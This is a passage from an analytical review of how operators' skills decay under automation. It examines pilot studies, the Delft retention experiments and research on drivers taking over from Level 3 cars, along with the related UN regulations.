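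The larger sample makes age a less likely explanation, but every long-haul pilot flew the A340 and every short-haul pilot the A320, so the difference between the groups could partly reflect the aircraft. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which makes that less likely, though Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that pilots may not be able to fly them identically by hand.

### Why the results differ

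The Munich researchers measured finer differences than Casner and colleagues did. On most airliner displays, one dot is half of full scale, so a pilot who drifted one and a half dots from the localizer would have failed the Munich standard but passed the NASA one. The Munich team also measured the average deviation, which can reveal a loss of precision in pilots who stay within the limits. Between 1,000 and 270 feet above the ground, the most demanding part of the approach, long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far from the beams as short-haul pilots, though their average deviations were still less than half a dot.

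The NASA experiment also had no group with plenty of recent practice. The 747 is a long-haul aircraft, so its pilots probably resembled the less practised groups in Munich. Without short-haul pilots for comparison, a moderate loss of precision would have been easy to miss.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested thirty airline pilots on five basic instrument manoeuvres flown without automation. Their performance was below the strict standard required for an airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had rated their own skills more highly than their flying justified.

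Some of the gap in Munich may reflect how much deviation pilots were willing to tolerate. Long-haul pilots more often held a steady offset from the localizer, while others kept correcting. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest that holding an offset saves mental effort for pilots who are out of practice. But all the pilots were told to fly as accurately as possible, so preference is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

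### What a comparison between pilots can show

Neither team tested the same pilots before and after a period without practice. Casner and colleagues had no scores from the years when their participants navigated by VOR, and they inferred forgetting from what the pilots said about their past training. Comparing flights with and without the computer does not solve this problem, because navigating without a map is harder even for someone who has forgotten nothing. A group of similar pilots who still used VOR regularly would have shown how many errors came from the task's difficulty.

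The Munich studies do have a comparison group, but

difference between groups = effect of less practice + effect of everything else that differs.

Pilots may also practise less because they are less confident. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) quotes an airline's comment that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones. Some pilots avoid it for fear of triggering an alert in the airline's flight-data monitoring. If weaker pilots avoid practice, a survey will show a correlation between practice and skill even if practice has little effect on skill. This is less of a problem for the Munich pilots, whose number of landings depended mostly on their routes.

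Small samples make the reassuring results especially uncertain. If all 16 pilots succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and hand flying during the arrival or approach, but only two participants practised without the flight director, which is too few to show that practice makes no difference.

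If volunteers are better than average, the 747 results also overstate how well typical pilots fly without automation. That would strengthen the evidence for navigation problems, since even these pilots had them, but weaken the evidence that pilots retain their hand-flying skills.

A safety case does not always need to establish why pilots perform poorly without the automation. An airline that relies on its pilots to navigate when the computer fails needs to know whether they can do it today, and a test like the NASA one measures that directly. The cause matters when the airline chooses a remedy. More practice will help if the skill has faded, but if the task is too hard even for pilots who practice regularly, a backup map would help more.

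Such a test also cannot show how quickly skills fade. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, cites Casner and colleagues for a decline of about 30% in cognitive skills over four months without practice, but they measured no such decline. The four months come from an older experiment they discuss, in which people trained, stopped flying and returned for a retest. The 30% may be the share of variation in navigation errors that Casner and colleagues linked to mind-wandering.

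Leonidov uses the figure to help estimate how often pilots should train, assuming that skill decays exponentially and should not fall below 80% of its starting level. With a 30% loss in four months, a pilot would reach that floor after

4 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.7) ≈ 2.5 months.

The arithmetic is simple enough, but an airline that set its training schedule this way would be relying on a measurement nobody made.

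### Pilots returning after months away

The COVID-19 pandemic grounded many pilots who had been flying regularly. Fortune (2021) reports that Rajee Olaganathan, a researcher at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, searched a US database of incident reports for cases linked to a lack of proficiency. She found one in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the following eight months, all involving landings. The number rose even though there were far fewer flights. But 11 reports is a very small sample, and pilots may have become more willing to blame lack of practice once it was widely discussed.

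*The role of self study in addressing competency decline among airline pilots* surveyed 234 grounded pilots, who had expected their manual flying skill to decline most. They recovered it quickly when they returned, but needed significantly longer to regain other kinds of proficiency. This fits the NASA results, although the pilots assessed their own proficiency.

Flight recorder data doesn't depend on pilots assessing themselves or volunteering for a study. In *What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring?*, Li, Nichanian and colleagues analysed 4,761 events from 123,140 flights at one airline between June 2019 and May 2021, a period in which flights fell by about 70%. They grouped the events by type, aircraft and phase of flight, but they could not measure the effect of absence without knowing how long each pilot had been away.

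More recent flight data have a similar limitation. At one airline outside Europe, 25 to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, which is poor technique (Halldale). Without earlier data on the same pilots, nobody can tell whether they lost the skill or never had it.

The most direct test of returning pilots is an FAA-funded simulator study by Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*. They compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24 months. Each flew a Boeing 737 or Airbus A320 simulator from Phoenix to Los Angeles, with no emergencies. The researchers analysed what the pilots said and did, and the simulator data.

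Pilots who had been away seemed to have forgotten more about how the autopilot and flight management system work than about the basics of flight control and engines. They still knew the standard flight profiles and the local terrain. Their ability to gather and combine information and to make estimates seemed to fade more than their planning, prediction and communication. Lubold and colleagues had thought that gathering and combining information might hold up fairly well because experienced pilots do it automatically. The pilots who had been away longest also seemed overloaded during take-off, climb, arrival and approach, although they did not report a significantly higher workload.

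Half of the 24 participants had difficulty programming and checking a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits, and the difficulty was unrelated to time away. If the researchers had tested only returning pilots, with no regular pilots for comparison, they could easily have blamed the difficulty on absence.

About five months later, 11 of the 16 absent pilots returned and flew the scenarios again. The first session had given them practice. It also took place after they had been away for at least six months, so there was still no score from before they stopped flying.

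## Beginners trained, then retested months later

Researchers can get the missing "before" score by training people who have never done the task and then testing them. They keep these people from practising for a set period and test them again.

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) taught instrument flying in an aircraft simulator to people without flying experience. They gave one group twice as much training as the other and retested both after four months. They scored procedures separately from control of the aircraft.

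The participants forgot enough of the procedures to matter in practice, but they retained their aircraft-control skills much better. Some measures of those skills showed a statistically significant loss, but none declined enough to matter operationally. For example, if a pilot's average altitude error grows from 40 to 55 feet and the limit is 300, a large enough experiment will detect the change, but the flight is no less safe. Testers therefore have to decide before any retest how much loss would be unacceptable.

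Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that pilots who have learned aircraft control well need only occasional practice to keep it, but that the mental side of instrument flying needs more frequent practice, however well they learned it. If so, a manufacturer cannot make up for missing refreshers on an emergency checklist with a longer original course. US rules follow a similar pattern. A private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but needs practice within the past six months to fly on instruments.

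With only one retest, the experiment could not show whether the participants forgot the procedures in the first week or the fourth month.

### Three groups in Delft

Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, tried to measure how skills fade over time by retesting people after different gaps. They trained 38 beginners, nearly all students, at Delft University of Technology. They used beginners because they could not expect pilots to stop flying for six months.

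Each participant sat in a fixed simulator in front of a display like an artificial horizon. A computer generated unpredictable errors in pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tilt to one side), and the participant used a sidestick to cancel both at once. The simulated aircraft was about the size of a Boeing 757 and flying close to a stall. It was slightly unstable, so it would drift if the participant did not correct it.

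Training consisted of 100 runs of 90 seconds, spread over four days, or two and a half hours of tracking in all. Participants saw their scores after every run. The score was the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, so lower was better. The researchers then formed three groups with similar results:

| Participants | Short retests (5 runs each) | Final retest (25 runs) |
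|---|---|---|
| 13 | None | 6 months |
| 13 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 2 and 4 months | 6 months |

By the end of training, the average error was about 1.30° in pitch and 1.76° in roll. At each group's first retest it was higher, by an average of 0.19° in pitch and 0.58° in roll. Those are increases of about 15% and 33%, but they are small compared with what the participants had learned. Their very first runs serve as an untrained condition. The learning curves fitted to the data start at about 4.9° in pitch, averaged over the groups, which gives

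share of gain surviving = (4.9 − 1.49) / (4.9 − 1.30) ≈ 95%.

The same calculation for roll gives about 87%. Both figures are far above the 52% that Tatel's trend predicts for accuracy after six months, and are consistent with the earlier finding that people retain continuous control well.

Wijlens and colleagues attribute the larger loss in roll to less overlearning. Participants reached a plateau sooner in pitch, so more of their 100 runs were extra practice for pitch than for roll. Roll errors were also harder to see on the display, which may have made roll control harder to learn.

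Participants differed widely, which the averages do not show. Eight of the 38 stayed within the normal end-of-training range in both pitch and roll throughout the final retest, including three who had not practised for six months. Another participant was still considerably worse than at the end of training after 25 runs, and had become worse in roll during the session. A safety case has to allow for operators like this one, even when the average is good.

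### Did the loss level off?

The groups first tested after two, three and six months had all lost about the same amount of control skill. The researchers concluded that this skill drops quickly in the first months and then levels off. They had expected people to forget little at first and then faster.

The groups were too small to establish this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

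n = 16 / d² participants in each group.

With 13 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The loss could have grown considerably between two and six months without producing a significant result. Wijlens and colleagues recommend at least doubling the groups, but even with 26 people in each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

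Another possible explanation is that participants had not yet warmed up when they were retested. The end-of-training score came from the last two runs of a long session, while the retest score came from the first two runs of a new one, so some of the difference might have appeared after a single night. A loss caused by lack of warm-up would be about as large after two months as after six, which is the pattern the researchers found. Retesting a group the next day would show how much of the loss had this cause. Wijlens and colleagues call for a larger experiment with gaps ranging from hours to years.

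### Modelling the person at the controls

An error score shows that someone has become worse but not why. Wijlens (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, looked for the cause by fitting a mathematical model to each participant's stick movements. In simplified form, the model is

stick movement = gain × (error + lead × rate at which the error is changing),

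where the error and its rate of change are those of a fraction of a second earlier. That fraction of a second is the delay, the time a person takes to see the error and respond. The gain is how strongly the person corrects an error of a given size. The lead is how much they allow for where the error is heading. The full model also describes the arm muscles.

Suppose the error is 2° and shrinking by 1° per second. A person with a gain of 3 and no lead moves the stick by 3 × 2 = 6 units. With a lead of one second, the same person moves it by 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 units, because the error is already shrinking. The simulated aircraft was slow to respond, so anyone who ignored the trend would tend to overshoot.

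For every run, a computer searched for the values that best reproduced the participant's stick movements from the errors on the display. Wijlens could then compare the values before and after the gap:

| | Start of training | End of training | After the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in pitch | 2.2 | 3.1 | Higher at first |
| Gain in roll | 1.4 | 2.1 | Higher at first |
| Delay in pitch | About 0.43 s | 0.31 s | Similar or shorter |
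| Delay in roll | About 0.46 s | 0.34 s | Similar or shorter |
| Lead | Widely scattered | Widely scattered | No clear change |

The participants had therefore kept the quicker responses they gained in training, but they now corrected errors more forcefully. In the group with no practice for six months, the fitted pitch gain rose from about 3.0 at the end of training to 4.2 at the start of the retest, then fell during the session. Higher gain had accompanied smaller errors during training, but after the gap both gain and errors were higher. One plausible interpretation is that participants had forgotten how strongly the aircraft reacted to the stick and were overcorrecting.

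Wijlens suggests that some of the jump may reflect a fresh start rather than forgetting, because participants also pushed harder at the start of training sessions and eased off as their attention faded. Comparing the retest with the first runs of the last training day, instead of its final runs, would help separate the two effects.

When participants corrected pitch, they also moved the stick slightly in roll, and vice versa. This habit accounted for up to 8% of their stick input, and it did not change with training or over the gap before the retest.

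The model fitted only moderately well, reproducing on average about 65% of the variation in stick movement in pitch and 58% in roll. Researchers developed the method for experienced people controlling one axis, and Wijlens acknowledges that beginners controlling two axes were at the limit of what it could handle. The estimates of lead were too scattered to show whether participants kept their ability to anticipate, which this aircraft required.

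### Relearning and refreshers

The 25-run final retest also measured how quickly the participants recovered. Wijlens and colleagues described learning with the curve

error on run i = plateau + (1 − F)^i × (starting error − plateau).

F is the share of the remaining gap that a person closes with each run. At F = 6.45%, the fitted value in pitch for the group with no intermediate retest, halving the gap takes ln(0.5) / ln(1 − 0.0645), or about 10 runs. The same calculation can be made for the other fitted curves:

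| Runs needed to halve the gap | In training | At six months |
|---|---|---|
| No practice in between, pitch | 10 | 3 |
| No practice in between, roll | 15 | 10 |
| Five runs at three months, pitch | 8 | 3 |
| Five runs at three months, roll | 13 | 3 |

Participants thus recovered faster than they had first learned, although they had much less to recover. In the group with no practice, the fitted error in pitch fell by about 0.06° after the first step of the retest curve, compared with 0.29° at the same point in training. The curve did not work for the people retested at two and four months, because they had lost so little skill by six months that the best fit in pitch had a plateau of −2.03°, an impossible value for this kind of error.

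The short retests also served as refreshers. Two months after training, five runs (seven and a half minutes of tracking) brought errors back to a level statistically indistinguishable from that at the end of training. After three months, five runs were not enough. Wijlens and colleagues cautiously suggest that short, frequent refreshers work better than longer, less frequent ones.

The final retest gives this advice little support. In roll, the fitted error at the start was 2.09° for people who had not practised at all, 2.76° for those with one session at three months and 1.92° for those with sessions at two and four months. The group with one refresher did worse than the group with none. Five runs are unlikely to have damaged anyone's skill, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so chance is the most likely explanation. But chance could equally explain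 why five runs were enough at two months and not at three.

Testing refreshers for operators who supervise automation requires a different experiment, because a supervisor first has to notice that something has gone wrong. The Delft participants were in control throughout and always knew they had to act. A useful trial would vary what people practise as well as when. One group might practise manual control, another might practise diagnosing hidden failures, and a third might get no refresher. All three would then face a failure they had not been told to expect.

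### Running a delayed retest

Every retest is also practice, so the Delft comparison across gaps is unaffected by earlier retests only at each group's first retest. Using separate people for each gap avoids this problem but is expensive, because detecting a medium-sized difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group, or 256 for four gaps. A manufacturer that cannot afford this could test one group immediately after training and another at the longest gap it intends to rely on.

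Drop-outs make the results harder to interpret. Five of the 43 people who entered the Delft experiment left before the end. Suppose 20 nurses train on a pump, 15 return six months later and 12 of them pass. The reported pass rate would be 80%, but the rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 60% (if the five missing nurses would all have failed) to 85% (if they would all have passed). The tester should publish that range and compare the training scores of those who left with those who stayed. Paying participants mainly for the final session may also bring more of them back.

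The Delft researchers chose how long each person waited before the retest partly based on availability, so the groups could have differed in ways not reflected in their training scores. A safer method is to sort participants into sets with similar scores, then randomly assign the waiting times within each set.

Unreported practice can make a skill seem more durable than it is. Participants in Delft agreed to stay out of other flying and tracking experiments, and at every retest the researchers asked about activities that might have helped or hindered them. But people remember six months of activity poorly. A short monthly diary would be better, and a hospital could check the device's log to see which staff had used it. The tester can then separate people who practised from the rest in the analysis.

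A retest also measures something different if participants have time to prepare. The students in Delft knew they would be coming back and what they would have to do. This may be realistic for an annual check that staff can revise for, but a retest of emergency skills should start without a refresher or a hint about what will fail. The tester can then give the refresher and test again, preferably with a different failure.

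The same applies to training pilots to recover from stalls and other upsets, in which the aircraft is at an extreme angle or speed. Pilots who handle a surprise stall straight after the lesson have shown that they can apply what they just learned. To find out whether they still can months later, before their next simulator session, the airline has to give them another surprise stall then, without a practice stall first.

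Testers should report the first attempt and the speed of recovery separately. A slow first attempt followed by quick relearning suggests that the operator needs a short warm-up or refresher before starting work. In the Delft study, even the score for the start of the retest was an average of two runs. The analysis also left out the first eight seconds of every run, while participants were steadying the aircraft and adjusting to the task. That is reasonable when measuring steady control, but an operator who has to take over suddenly may have little more than those eight seconds.

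### From students to professionals

The students practiced tracking for only two and a half hours, far less than a pilot flies over a career. Extra practice seems to protect a skill, so an experienced pilot should lose less basic control than the students did, and related flying during the gap would also help. The Delft percentages therefore cannot serve as estimates for airline crews. The experiment also did not test procedures, although people forgot these most in 1971.

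That contrast between procedures and control will probably carry over better than the amounts. The airline pilots tested in the 747 simulator likewise flew by hand fairly well but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

Experience also protects less against forgetting things people learned long ago and seldom use. Casner, Heraldez and Jones gave ten questions from the test that private pilots take to 60 pilots, who scored 74.8% on average. That figure does not measure forgetting, because it can't be compared with each pilot's original answers.

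Researchers can study licensed pilots directly, as Seltzer and McBrayer (1971) did with 70 private and commercial pilots in *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill*. Military cadets are another option because they are closer to future professionals than most students are. *Gender Differences and Cognitive Abilities in the Transfer of Training* tested ten male and eight female Air Force Academy cadets and found that men and women retained basic instrument skills about equally well over periods of up to a year. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

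Beginners are the best stand-ins for professionals when the task is nearly new to the professionals too. An experienced nurse may have had one morning's training on a new pump, and a veteran pilot may have practised a new emergency procedure twice. They may have practised the new steps no more than a student in an experiment has, and they may go just as long before needing them.

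## Drivers facing their first request to take over

Almost every driver is a beginner at taking control back from a car. With Level 3 (conditional) automation, the car does all the driving under limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away to do something else. With Level 2 automation, the driver has to supervise the whole time. Before a Level 3 car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request to signal that the driver must resume control. Honda launched the first Level 3 system in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW followed in Germany in 2022 and 2024, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025).

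Ordinary driving lessons and tests do not cover takeovers, so an owner's first takeover request comes on a public road unless the dealer or manufacturer arranges practice.

### From the signal to steady control

A takeover request may be a sound, a visual message, a vibration or a combination of these. The driver has to put down the phone or laptop, look up, move hands and feet to the controls, work out what the traffic is doing, choose a response, and steer or brake. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually record that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2° or the brake pedal moves more than 10%.

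Some researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands reach the wheel. But that movement is largely a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations, so it is a poor guide to whether the driver understands what is happening.

The time budget is the time between the request and the moment at which the driver must have resumed control. Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

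time budget = takeover time + buffer.

After taking over, the driver needs a buffer of time to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre. With a time budget of 10 seconds and a takeover time of 3 seconds, for example, the driver has 7 seconds left to change lanes before a construction site. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the full 10 seconds.

Across 520 published results, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, drivers watching a video responded in 2.42 seconds to a visual signal and in 1.88 seconds when the seat or wheel also vibrated.

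Drivers who take over quickly do not necessarily take over well. They tend to take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, they took over in 2.10 seconds when given five seconds and in 2.89 seconds when given seven. Liang and colleagues report that tight time budgets can produce quick responses followed by poor control, because drivers overreact. Researchers therefore also measure the quality of a takeover, for example by how close the car came to a collision or how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. These measures can conflict, since a driver who brakes hard may stay well clear of the car in front but frighten everyone on board.

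Drivers also regain control of the car sooner than they return to normal driving. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites on-road research which found that drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as they do in manual driving.

### Drivers with and without preparation

Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) tested how much drivers' prior familiarity with takeover requests matters. They compared four groups in a driving simulator. One group got no introduction, another got a description, a third experienced a request, and the fourth got both. All four then faced two takeover situations.

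Preparation helped more in the first situation than in the second, probably because by the second, even drivers who had started with no introduction had learned from the first request what the signal meant and what they had to do.

This result affects how to read much of the earlier research. Most previous experiments included a session to familiarise participants with takeover requests, because a researcher comparing two alarm sounds, for example, does not want participants to be unsure what the alarm means. But the researcher then measures a participant's second or third response. The first response, which is the most difficult, happened in the practice session, and nobody analysed it.

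Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers take 5 seconds to respond to their first request and 3 seconds to respond to each one after that. An experiment with one practice request and four measured ones would produce an average of 3 seconds. Without practice, the average of all four requests would be (5 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 3.5 seconds. A carmaker that relied on either figure would underestimate how long a new owner needs to respond to a first request. To avoid this, researchers have to leave some participants unprepared and report their first response separately.

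Hergeth and colleagues also found that drivers with no introduction reported the highest trust in the automation, both before and after using it. Trust rose in all four groups over the session, despite two takeover requests. Kraus (2019) found in *The more you know* that takeovers temporarily lowered trust, and that information given beforehand prevented this drop. The results are compatible because a brief drop can disappear by the end of a session.

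High trust among unprepared drivers is a concern because they most need to stay ready. An owner who has never been told about the system's limits has little reason to expect a request to take over. Even the unprepared group in the simulator was probably more alert than such an owner, since people who volunteer for a driving experiment expect something to happen.

### Familiar situations and heavier traffic

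A driver may know what a takeover request is but still struggle with the traffic at that moment. In *The Impact of Situational Complexity and Familiarity on Takeover Quality*, Scharfe, Zeeb and Russwinkel (2020) varied familiarity and traffic separately to compare their effects.

Twenty people with an average age of 26 drove a simulator with a surrounding view. In each trial, the car drove itself for about two minutes at 120 km/h while the participant played a quiz on a tablet. The car then issued a takeover request, with no immediate danger, and the participant had to choose whether to move left, move right or follow the car ahead. The six traffic scenarios had from zero to six other vehicles that mattered to the decision. Each participant drove every scenario three times, for 18 takeovers in total.

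The researchers rated videos of the takeovers from 1 (perfect) to 10 (loss of control). Scores of 2 or 3 indicate imprecision, 4 to 6 driving errors, and 7 to 9 danger to the driver or others. Scores improved by 0.24 points on average with each repetition of a scenario and worsened by 0.17 points with each step up in traffic complexity. Both effects were statistically significant but small. Familiarity with the scenario explained about 1% of the variation in scores, and traffic about 3%.

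All the participants had practised takeovers in a ten-minute learning session beforehand, so the experiment compared drivers who had some experience with the same drivers after they had gained more. The small effect therefore doesn't show that familiarity hardly matters. If most of the learning happens at the first request, as Hergeth and colleagues' results suggest, it was over before Scharfe and colleagues began to measure. Another explanation they offer for the small effect is that their participants drove regularly on motorways and already knew the traffic situations well.

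When the researchers added driving habits and participants' own ratings of the task, their model explained 58% of the variation, and familiarity was no longer significant. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the data on habits came from only 20 people, and the analysis seems to have treated each person's repeated takeovers as independent.

Many takeovers scored 4, the mildest grade of driving error. Drivers left too little distance, braked too hard, or failed to signal or check their mirrors. They made these mistakes after practice, with no emergency and plenty of time.

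### What training adds

*Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* reports a 2026 experiment in which Wang, Wang and colleagues in Guangzhou compared forms of training. They recruited 48 people who had held a Chinese driving licence for no more than a year and had never used driver assistance, and assigned 16 to each of three groups.

All groups learned how to operate the system. The second group also discussed recent crashes and learned about the limits of Level 3 automation, the effects of distraction and drivers' legal responsibilities. The third group covered all of this, and an instructor also taught them to scan the road and mirrors before switching off the automation, and then to watch the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. They practised the takeover four times and were told after each attempt how quickly and accurately they had responded.

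Each participant then faced four requests to take over in a simulator while doing either arithmetic at their own pace or a memory task at a pace set by the computer. The requests came 6 or 10 seconds before the car reached a construction site or a fog bank. The table shows the differences from the group that learned only how to operate the system.

| | Knowledge and responsibility | Knowledge, responsibility and practice |
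|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter |
| Share of time looking at the road ahead before the request | 10.7 percentage points higher | 13.1 percentage points higher |
| Average distance from lane centre | No significant difference | 0.11 m less |
| Workload reported by the driver (0–20) | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower |

Practice did not make drivers respond sooner than the lessons alone did, but it seems to have made their steering steadier and reduced their effort after they responded. A tester who measured only takeover time would have seen no benefit from the practice.

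Trained drivers were looking at the road more before the request came (second row of the table), and those who had practised also completed fewer of the arithmetic problems. Trained drivers may therefore have responded faster partly because they were supervising the car more closely, not because they were better at taking over. Closer supervision is good for safety, but Level 3 is supposed to let drivers look away. A manufacturer could not safely assume that owners would stay this watchful after months of uneventful trips.

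The experiment also cannot show how people respond to their first takeover request. Before the training, every participant had a 30-minute introduction and a practice drive that included a takeover request, so even the least trained group had some training. Wang and colleagues tested everyone immediately after the training, and they call for follow-up tests weeks or months later. Research on simpler driver assistance has examined in more detail how long the effects of such instruction last.

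Wang and colleagues report that China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Their results suggest that such training should include practice as well as explanation, at least for new drivers. Experienced drivers might benefit less because they already read traffic well.

### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157, which more than 50 countries and other parties apply, covers automated lane keeping systems, the type of Level 3 system on sale. According to Hua and colleagues, it requires these systems to give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over. The regulation limited them to 60 km/h when the UN adopted it in 2020, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than twice as far in those 10 seconds as it does at 60 km/h.

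The studies that Liang and colleagues collected give some support to a 10-second budget. Many experiments used a budget of 7 seconds, and in several of them drivers had too little time to understand the traffic properly. In the review's examples, the recommended budgets exceeded the average takeover time by about 6 seconds. Adding this to an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds gives about 8.65 seconds, a little under 10.

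The recommended time budgets are weaker evidence than they seem. Liang and colleagues list 11 example studies, with recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the 11, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tested. If drivers do better with 7 seconds than with 4, that doesn't show that 7 is enough. Only four of the studies tested a budget of 10 seconds or more. One of these compared budgets of 3 to 60 seconds and recommended 10, while another compared 3, 7, 11 and 15 and recommended 15.

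Averages also hide the minority of drivers who take much longer than the few seconds most people need to respond. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data like these, only about 1% would take more than 10 seconds to respond. But about 16% would take more than 6 seconds, leaving them less than 4 seconds of a 10-second budget to complete the manoeuvre. In another experiment, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the limit the researchers had chosen.

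This calculation is probably too pessimistic about emergencies, because those older drivers were under little time pressure. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers and found that people take longer to resume control when they are not under time pressure. Takeover times also varied more among drivers occupied with another task. A driver who takes 8 seconds before a planned motorway exit might take 4 if a lorry were stopped ahead, though possibly with worse control.

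There is little direct evidence on first-time users. Researchers have mostly tested people who had just practised, for whom the 10-second figure is reasonable in simple situations. Hergeth and colleagues' experiment suggests that people without practice do worse at their first request, but it does not show how many extra seconds they need. Hua and colleagues conclude that 10 seconds is often enough when the driver's other activity is undemanding, but may be too short when an obstacle appears suddenly or the driver is deeply absorbed in that activity. They find no universally accepted threshold.

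With a longer fixed time budget, drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, and beyond a certain point the extra time adds little safety. Liang and colleagues favour a budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic. The car would predict how long the driver needs and add a buffer. It could allow more time for a driver's first request, which would be easy to identify if each driver had a profile, but predicting the response of a driver it has never observed would be much harder.

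### The new rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which also cover cars that need no driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to make a safety case and run a safety management system. The rules take two forms because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and the other is UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals.

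For systems that still rely on a person, the rules require the car to check that the user is ready before it transfers control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT. This deals with the handover more directly than a fixed number of seconds can. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state, which limits the harm when a driver misses a request altogether. This could happen because the driver has fallen asleep, which Hua and colleagues list among the documented misuses of Level 3 systems.

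A readiness check helps less when a driver responds but does the wrong thing. During the drafting, negotiators discussed where the user should have looked before taking over. A proposal from April 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), listed the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and noted that one glance might suffice in some situations but not in others. A camera that confirms a driver looked in the mirror cannot easily confirm that they noticed a motorcycle in it.

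Manufacturers must also give users clear guidance on how the system works, its limits and safety precautions. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, welcomes this requirement and points out that a car's technical ability to drive does not ensure that everyday drivers will know how to use it safely. Such guidance resembles the description that one of Hergeth and colleagues' groups received, but it does not give drivers the experience of a request to take over.

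The rules will take time to have an effect. The United Nations (2026) said in a notice dated 30 July 2026 that Regulation 185 will enter into force on the date set in its text, for countries that have neither objected nor opted out. Officials were still drafting guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence manufacturers should supply, with a revised version due in September (*GlobalAutoRegs' Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation (2026)*). That guidance would be a sensible place to ask for tests with drivers who have never received a takeover request.

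Few drivers may be affected in the meantime. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some carmakers have paused their Level 3 systems because demand is low, costs are high and the systems work only in narrow conditions. Some plan to bring them back or to move straight to cars that do not need the driver as a fallback.

### Whether quick learning is enough

There is a good argument that poor first responses matter little, since people learn quickly and a driver may get hundreds more requests. In Hergeth and colleagues' experiment, preparation already mattered less by the second request. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road studies in which drivers responded faster over several rides. Requests are also frequent, because tunnels, roadworks, bad weather and merging traffic can all exceed the system's limits. Most drivers will therefore get their first practice in a routine situation, perhaps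 on the first day.

New users may also be cautious. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A person hidden in front did the driving, and the assessors knew that the automation was simulated. Although they were allowed to look away, they generally kept watching the traffic and stayed ready to intervene. However, these assessors train driving examiners and had to describe their thoughts aloud throughout, so an owner who bought the system to answer emails is likely to behave differently.

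The argument is weaker for a whole fleet of cars than for one driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 200 is an emergency and that a million people start using Level 3 systems. If emergencies are equally likely at any request, about

1,000,000 × 1/200 = 5,000

of those people will face an emergency the first time the car asks them to take over. They will have had no routine request to learn from. More first-time users will follow whenever someone borrows the car, hires one on holiday or buys it second-hand.

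Routine requests may also be poor preparation for an emergency. A driver who has taken the wheel before each of twenty tunnels knows the signal and the controls, but has not practiced working out why the car has suddenly stopped driving itself. Similarly, practice with puzzling instrument readings did not help the airline pilots in the 747 simulator with hidden faults.

Quick learning is a reason to arrange the first request in advance. If a single experience makes a large difference, a dealer could provide it in a simulator, or the car could issue a practice request on an empty stretch of road before it lets a new driver look away. This would cost little and would remove the worst case, in which a driver has to learn what the signal means during an emergency. Because some people will skip the practice, the manufacturer would still have to test how drivers without it respond to an unexpected,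 real hazard.

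## Trials with drivers who are new to the system

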